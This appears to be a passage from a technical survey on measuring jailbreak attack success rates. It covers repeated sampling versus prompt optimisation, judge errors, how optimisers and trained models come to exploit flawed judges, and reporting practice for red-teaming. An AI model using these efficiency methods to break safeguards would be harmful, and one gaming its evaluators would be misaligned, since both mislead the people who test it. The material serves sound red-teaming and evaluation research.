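
Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a still faster decline under strong attacks. They show that the form of the decline depends on the most resistant goals. If some goals have a chance of success per attempt arbitrarily close to zero, the share of goals that have resisted every attempt falls as a power of the number of attempts. If even the hardest goal has some minimum chance of success, that share eventually falls exponentially. They saw signs of the exponential pattern on Llama 3.2 3B, where an optimised attack succeeded around 10%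 of the time on even the most resistant goals.

Biroli attributes the exponential pattern to the size of the test set. With a finite list of goals, repeated attempts eventually leave only the hardest one unachieved, and the chance that it stays unachieved falls exponentially, whatever the wider population of goals looks like. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets, the exponential pattern began later in larger subsets, which supports this explanation for those data. It doesn't rule out a real minimum failure rate under the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues used. Either way, a scan with ten goals will reach the exponential stage early, and its ASR@N will then depend on one or two goals.

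The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of the responses from Qwen 2.5 3B as unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind check of 500 responses by hand, only 14% of those Granite Guardian had counted as successes were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest goals, 2 of the 97 responses that only Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses on those goals, which gives a goal a 76% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. At high N, a measured ASR@N can therefore consist largely of the judge's mistakes. Biroli's comparison with the beta model had the same outcome when the HarmBench classifier was the judge and when a success required both judges to flag the response.

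### Sampling instead of optimising

Since a weak prompt can succeed with enough attempts, an attacker has to decide how much effort to put into improving it. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat this as dividing one computing budget between optimisation steps and generations. They ran five existing attacks on 100 HarmBench goals and stored the prompt from every step, with many sampled responses to each. This let them work out what any mixture of steps and samples would have achieved. Their baseline is the usual procedure, which optimises a prompt to the end and generates a single response without random sampling.

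One optimisation step used as much computation as 35 to 392 generations, depending on the attack. Moving effort from optimisation to sampling reached the same success rate with up to 100 times less computation, or raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation. The mixture that matched the baseline's level of harm with the least computation used 100 to 200 generations. Spreading the generations over all the steps or saving them for the end made little difference.

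Their figures for the gradient-based attack GCG show how large the effect can be. The table gives success rates on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Optimisation steps | One generation | 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 46% |
| 250 | 37% | 79% |

Five optimisation steps followed by 50 generations did better than 250 steps followed by one generation. Each step took as much computation as 92 generations, so the shorter run used about 45 times less computation. The extra steps still helped when 50 generations followed, raising the rate from 46% to 79%.

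Beyer and colleagues compared each attack's later prompts with its first prompt, using 50 generations for each. Only the GCG attack and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts over time. Much of the other attacks' success may come from the number of responses they sample. This is another reason to measure the starting setting as carefully as the final one when searching over prompt options.

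Which target model has the higher attack success rate can depend on the number of generations. After 250 steps of GCG, Gemma 3 1B had a lower success rate than Llama 3.1 8B with one generation (20% against 37%) but a higher one with 50 (87% against 79%). The best objective can also depend on the number of generations. Beyer and colleagues tried an alternative objective that only makes the target's first word less predictable. Its success rate on Gemma was 6% with one generation, well below that of the usual objective, but 79% with 50.

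They also found that the judge's graded scores during an attack fell into clusters: refusals, compliant but useless or irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. GCG turned refusals into compliance but did not make the compliant answers more harmful. A surrogate fitted to graded scores could likewise favour settings that mostly produce useless answers.

The 100-fold saving doesn't apply to Bayesian optimisation of prompt options. Four of the five attacks have steps that need heavy computation on open models, whereas fitting a surrogate to a few hundred results needs almost none. A search over options uses its computing budget on generations in either case, and must decide which settings to use for them. Part of the gain also comes from counting a goal as broken if any one of many attempts succeeds, which is a looser standard than judging a single response.

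### Three generations per prompt

Everyday scans use far fewer repeats. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) used garak to run 35 probes, with three generations each, on three models trained to reason step by step and three similar models that were not. The average attack success rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the others.

Reasoning lowered the rate by an average of 3 points across the three pairs of models. The rate fell by 4.2 points in the DeepSeek pair and 5.1 points in the Llama pair, and rose by 0.3 points in the Qwen pair. If these pairs are representative of reasoning models in general, a 95% interval for the average effect runs from about −10 to +4 points. Settling whether the effect is real would require more pairs of models, because more generations from these three would barely narrow the interval.

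Having only three generations per prompt is a bigger limitation for the single-probe results. For an automated attack called TAP, all six published rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine prompts with three generations each. The rate rose from 3.7% on DeepSeek-V3 to 81.5% on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, presumably from 1 success to 22, which is too large an increase to be chance. In the Llama pair, the rate fell from 48.1% to 25.9%, presumably from 13 successes to 7. Even if all 27 generations were independent, that difference would be less than two standard errors.

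A prompt that works 5% of the time will usually fail in all of three generations, but a few generations per goal can be enough to estimate how success rates are spread if there are many goals. When Feng and colleagues cut their data to about 800 attempts per combination, the average prediction error was 3.0 points with 80 goals and ten attempts each, and 3.4 points with all 159 goals and five attempts each, which is garak's default number.

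Nearly all these measurements come from small or superseded models. Freenor's target dates from May 2024, and the newest model in Krishna and colleagues' scan dates from March 2025. The largest target had 9 billion parameters in Biroli's experiments and 8 billion in Beyer and colleagues'. The fitted distributions, the best number of generations per variant and the computing savings would need to be measured again on a current model. Better-defended targets are likely to have more goals with success rates too low to measure. Even on Qwen 2.5 7B, when Biroli counted only successes that both judges accepted, none of the 10,000 variants succeeded for 43 of the 400 goals. For each of those goals, this shows only that the success rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

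## Whether attack success rate is the right quantity to maximise

Maximising attack success rate is useful only if a higher rate means that the target is easier to misuse. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published rates often can't support that conclusion. They say two rates are comparable only if they rest on the same definition of success, the same population of goals and the same limits on the attacker, and if the goals and judge measure what the tester defined.

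### Attempts, goals and harm

Their first example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. An attack that varies the target's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, and the gradient-based attack GCG had 31%. But the first attack got 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 sampling configurations, while GCG got one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the two rates don't show which attack is better.

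Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated sampling alone would succeed. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreaks on the same model, with about 50 attempts per request, and the best of them reached 88%. Most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The earlier study's own baseline was 31%, but it allowed only one response per request. A search that maximises ASR@N should therefore give its starting prompt the same N attempts as the prompts it is compared with.

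Ten of the 160 requests concerned political activities, which OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, and that seven were borderline and two harmless. The earlier study had treated success rates above 80% in this category as evidence of weak safeguards. Such requests also waste evaluations during a search, because a request that the target answers under every setting doesn't help to rank the settings.

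Researchers also disagree about what counts as harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, human raters counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice. The StrongREJECT rubric also considers how specific and convincing the response is. A compliant but useless answer could therefore count as a success under the first definition and score poorly under the second, even if both judges applied their definitions perfectly.

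### What judge errors do to a search

Let f be the true success rate, a the share of real successes that the judge catches, and b the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then, on average,

$$r=a f+b(1-f)$$

If a setting has a true success rate of 2%, and the judge detects 90% of successes but mislabels 5% of failures as successes, the reported success rate is 6.7%. Real successes contribute 1.8 percentage points of that and false ones contribute 4.9, so roughly three quarters of the reported successes are false.

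If b, the rate at which the judge counts failed attacks as successes, were the same for every setting, the search would still rank settings correctly. But b can depend on how the target phrases its refusals, which the options may change. Suppose a second setting never succeeds, but the target responds with long, on-topic refusals, and the judge counts 12% of them as successes. That beats the first setting's reported rate of 6.7%, so the search moves towards the second setting. Retesting on fresh data corrects the winner's curse, but it would repeat this mistake if it used the same judge.

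The same problem affects comparisons between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Because it makes different kinds of error on the two models, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the ranking of two models depended on the judge. A keyword rule gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

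### Recent measurements of judge error

*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The raters agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round). The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and many performed close to chance.

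The test included few of the plain refusals that most judges recognise, because every response in it had already been marked as a success by one judge, rightly or wrongly. Judges may therefore do better than chance in ordinary use. But the result applies to the responses that matter most in a search, which are those that make a setting look successful.

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, ran published attacks on Qwen2-7B and varied the language model that served as judge. One gradient-based attack had a success rate of 6% with one judge and 88% with another, although the judging instructions were identical. The ranking of attacks also changed, with an attack called PAIR scoring higher than the gradient-based one when Ministral was the judge (68% to 10%) but lower when Gemma was (84% to 88%). All the judges were small (8 to 12 billion parameters), and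 each also gave feedback during the attack, so the differences reflect the judge's effect on both the search and the final count.

Even a validated judge can be too inaccurate for a well-defended target. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 300 conversations and chose the best, which marked about 12% of failed attacks as successes and missed about 15% of successful ones. The paper puts the resulting error in attack success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, the average error is that small only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%, where false alarms and misses roughly cancel. If every attack on a target failed, this judge would still give a success rate of about 12%.

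### How optimisers find a judge's mistakes

An optimiser can fool the judge without being designed to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case, involving no attack, in which a prompt optimiser's judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every answer opened with stock text full of those words, which raised the score without improving the answers.

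*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this process by training language models on maths problems with a judge as the only source of reward. In one test, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer without the required formatting. A model primed to omit the formatting began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. An unprimed model omitted the formatting only five times in 76,800 answers and never learnt to exploit the flaw. So an optimiser has to come across a judge's mistake before it can exploit it. In a search over prompt options, language and formatting are the most likely to lead the optimiser to such a mistake, because they can change the form of the response.

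Jailbreak attacks show signs of the same behaviour. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as several attacks optimised their prompts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives. It samples many responses to randomly altered prompts, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

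### Second judges, corrections and human review

A second judge helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the worked example, requiring two such judges to agree would cut the share of reported successes that are false from 73% to 13%. But if the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the share would still be about 60%. Judges seem to share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges that were 51% to 59% accurate on the balanced test were only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges had misclassified.

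Another approach is to correct the reported rate for the judge's known errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in the notation above is

$$\hat f=\frac{r-b}{a-b}$$

The correction turns a reported rate of 6.7% into the true 2%, but the result depends heavily on b. If the judge flags 6% of failed attacks as successes and the tester assumes 5%, the corrected rate is about 3.2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in b dominate when successful attacks are rare. At a true rate of 2%, an error in b matters 49 times as much as an equal error in a. Estimating b from 400 hand-labelled failures would still leave a standard error of 1.1 percentage points.

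Shen and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by combining a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels, and using the human labels to limit the range of their estimates for a and b. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without such limits. Estimating the judge's errors separately for cases where it was more or less confident lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

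Neither method will correct the ranking if the tester applies one pair of error rates to every setting. The formula then rescales all the reported rates in the same way, so the setting that came first stays first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a correction across targets assumes the judge errs equally often on each. Making the same assumption across settings would hide the differences in judge error that a search can exploit.

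Human review of a finalist is simpler and often takes less work. Suppose the tester reserves 685 generations to retest one setting, and the judge has the error rates from the worked example. The judge would flag about 46 responses. A person who read them all would find about 12 real successes, or 1.8% of the 685 generations, and the judge would have missed only one or two more. A review at the end can't recover a good setting that the search dropped because of the judge's errors, so the tester should also read some responses from the leading settings during the search, including a few unflagged ones.

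Changing the judge's task can also help. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) extracted the substantive claims from each response and had the judge assess those. This lowered one reported success rate from 90% to 70%, within 5% of the human figure. Davis and colleagues have a language model guess from the response alone what the user asked for, then check the guess against the real request and several similar decoys. This method almost never counted a refusal as a success. For the gradient-based attack, it narrowed the range of success rates across judges from 82 percentage points to 12. But it missed many real successes, particularly in incomplete answers, so a low rate from this method doesn't show that a target is safe.

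Graded harm scores can guide a search, but they need checking too. In Davis and colleagues' tests, small judges using the StrongREJECT rubric gave refusals an average score of about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the human label was 0.

### One maximum or broad coverage

A perfect judge would still leave the question of whether to look for one setting with a high rate or many different failures. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, argue against testing with a fixed list of harmful requests. They start instead from written policies, each describing a whole category of harm, and let an attacking language model write any prompt that might make the target break the policy. They measure three things besides the success rate:

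- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the prompts succeed, after the removal of near-copies.
- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy.
- Fidelity is how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages, judged by how predictable they are to a small language model trained on such messages.

The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B on 14 policies. A prompt counted as successful only if the judge marked all five of its responses as unsafe, so a prompt that drew an unsafe response 80% of the time would count as successful only about a third of the time. The attacking model was also trained on its own successes, with the training examples chosen in different ways.

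| Training of the attacking model | Policies covered | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Successful prompts | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Successful prompts, similar ones removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Successful prompts, plus a preference for realistic ones | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Both adjustments | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

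Training for success alone more than doubled the success rate but slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing similar examples nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than 4 percentage points. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have chosen the second row and missed this trade-off.

Hu and colleagues describe their results as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no measure could improve without another getting worse. None of the trained versions in the table beats another on every measure, but an untested version might. The diversity score also depends on the judge, since a varied set of attacks that the judge wrongly counted as successful would score well.

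A search over prompt options can build breadth into its objective by choosing a set of settings instead of one. If S is the set, the tester can maximise the average, over all the goals, of the best success rate that any setting in S achieves:

$$F(S)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_{x\in S}p_g(x)$$

Suppose setting A succeeds 90% of the time on five of ten goals, B succeeds 80% of the time on the same five, and C succeeds 60% of the time on the other five. Each setting always fails on its remaining goals, so the average success rates are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. If each goal is scored by the better setting in a pair, the two settings with the highest averages, A and B, score 0.45 together, the same as A alone, while A and C score 0.75.

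The tester can build the set by repeatedly adding the setting that raises F most. If the rates are known, the resulting set scores at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of that size. If the rates are noisy, the maximum in the formula would favour lucky results, so the tester should calculate F from the surrogate's predictions.

### New goals, other targets and updates

Even with a perfect judge, a search can overfit to the goals it uses. Hu and colleagues checked for this by training their attacking model on nine policies and testing it on others. Training raised success rates two- to fourfold on both the training policies and the new ones. But with more than 3,000 training examples per policy, performance on the new policies started to fall. A search over a small grid has less room to overfit, though it may still pick a setting that suits one kind of request. Holding out whole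 categories of goals tests for this better than holding out random goals, which may closely resemble those used in the search.

Transfer to another target must also be tested separately. Hu and colleagues chose prompts by trying them on two small open models, then sent the best 30 per goal to larger commercial ones. They counted a goal as a success if any of the 30 prompts worked, and report success on 99.5% of goals for GPT-4o and 96% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. If each prompt had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one would work 96% of the time, so most of the individual prompts could have failed on the new target. To measure transfer, a tester should report how often each chosen setting works on both the original and new targets.

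Some targets change while the search is running. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because developers update or withdraw them without notice. A search that spans an update would combine results from two different targets, and the change might look like an effect of the options.

Testers can check for changes in the attack success rate during a search by retesting a fixed reference setting at regular intervals. If that setting's true rate fell from 0.30 to 0.10, 50 generations before the fall and 50 after would usually reveal it. Reliably detecting a fall to 0.20 would take about 290 before and 290 after. After a clear change, the tester should either restart the search or give the older results less weight. Developers may also suspend the tester's account during a run, and the results collected by then may not represent the untested settings.

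### What defenders can do with the results

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comparisons between success rates, but they accept that red-teaming can also be used just to find examples of failure. A developer can fix a confirmed failure without knowing how common it is. The best objective depends on how the defender will use the results. Hu and colleagues suggest coverage for discovering risks, diversity for collecting safety training data, and fidelity for estimating how often a product will fail with real users.

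Settings that exposed a real failure can become regression tests, which the developer reruns after every update. If a setting that used to work now fails in all of 50 independent generations, its success rate is probably below 6%, but an attacker may need only a small change to revive the attack. A short search around the old setting would test for that.

Hu and colleagues also used successful prompts to train a target to refuse, and measured the effect over two rounds. The success rate of an untrained attacking model fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, a drop of about a third. When they retrained the attacking model against each new version of the target, its success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, a drop of less than a fifth. Defenders who don't repeat the search after safety training may therefore overestimate the improvement. Defenders should also check that the target still answers harmless requests,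 since attacks on a model that refuses everything would have a success rate of zero.

To compare two safeguards, the tester should run a separate search against each, with the same goals, options and budget. Replaying settings found against the first safeguard would favour the second. The tester should repeat each search several times with different random seeds, and people should check the judge's errors separately for each safeguard. Plotting the best retested success rate against the number of generations would show whether a safeguard prevents failures or only makes them slower to find.

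The UK AI Security Institute found that an automated search raised many flags, which favours monitoring across requests over assessing each one alone.

### What to disclose

Readers can interpret the result of a search only if they know how the tester obtained it. A report should include:

- **Goals:** where they came from, which policy they would violate, and which ones the tester kept out of the search.
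- **Success:** the definition of harm, what counts as an attempt, and how the tester combined attempts on the same goal.
- **Judge:** its version and instructions, whether it also guided the search, and its error rates on responses from this target and the winning settings, with the number of human labels behind them.
- **Target:** the exact version, system prompt and sampling controls, the dates of the run, and any change in the reference setting's rate.
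- **Search:** the options and their levels, the surrogate and acquisition function, the number of complete runs, and any that failed.
- **Budget:** all generations, including those used for training, tuning and retests, with judge calls counted separately.
- **Baselines:** results for the starting setting and for random search with the same budget.
- **Results:** the winner's rate on reserved data with its uncertainty, the number of finalists, and success rates for each category of goal.

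Chouldechova and colleagues stress the judge's error rates in particular, because few jailbreak studies report them separately for each target. The report can describe the kinds of options without including the working prompts, which the tester can send privately to the target's developer.
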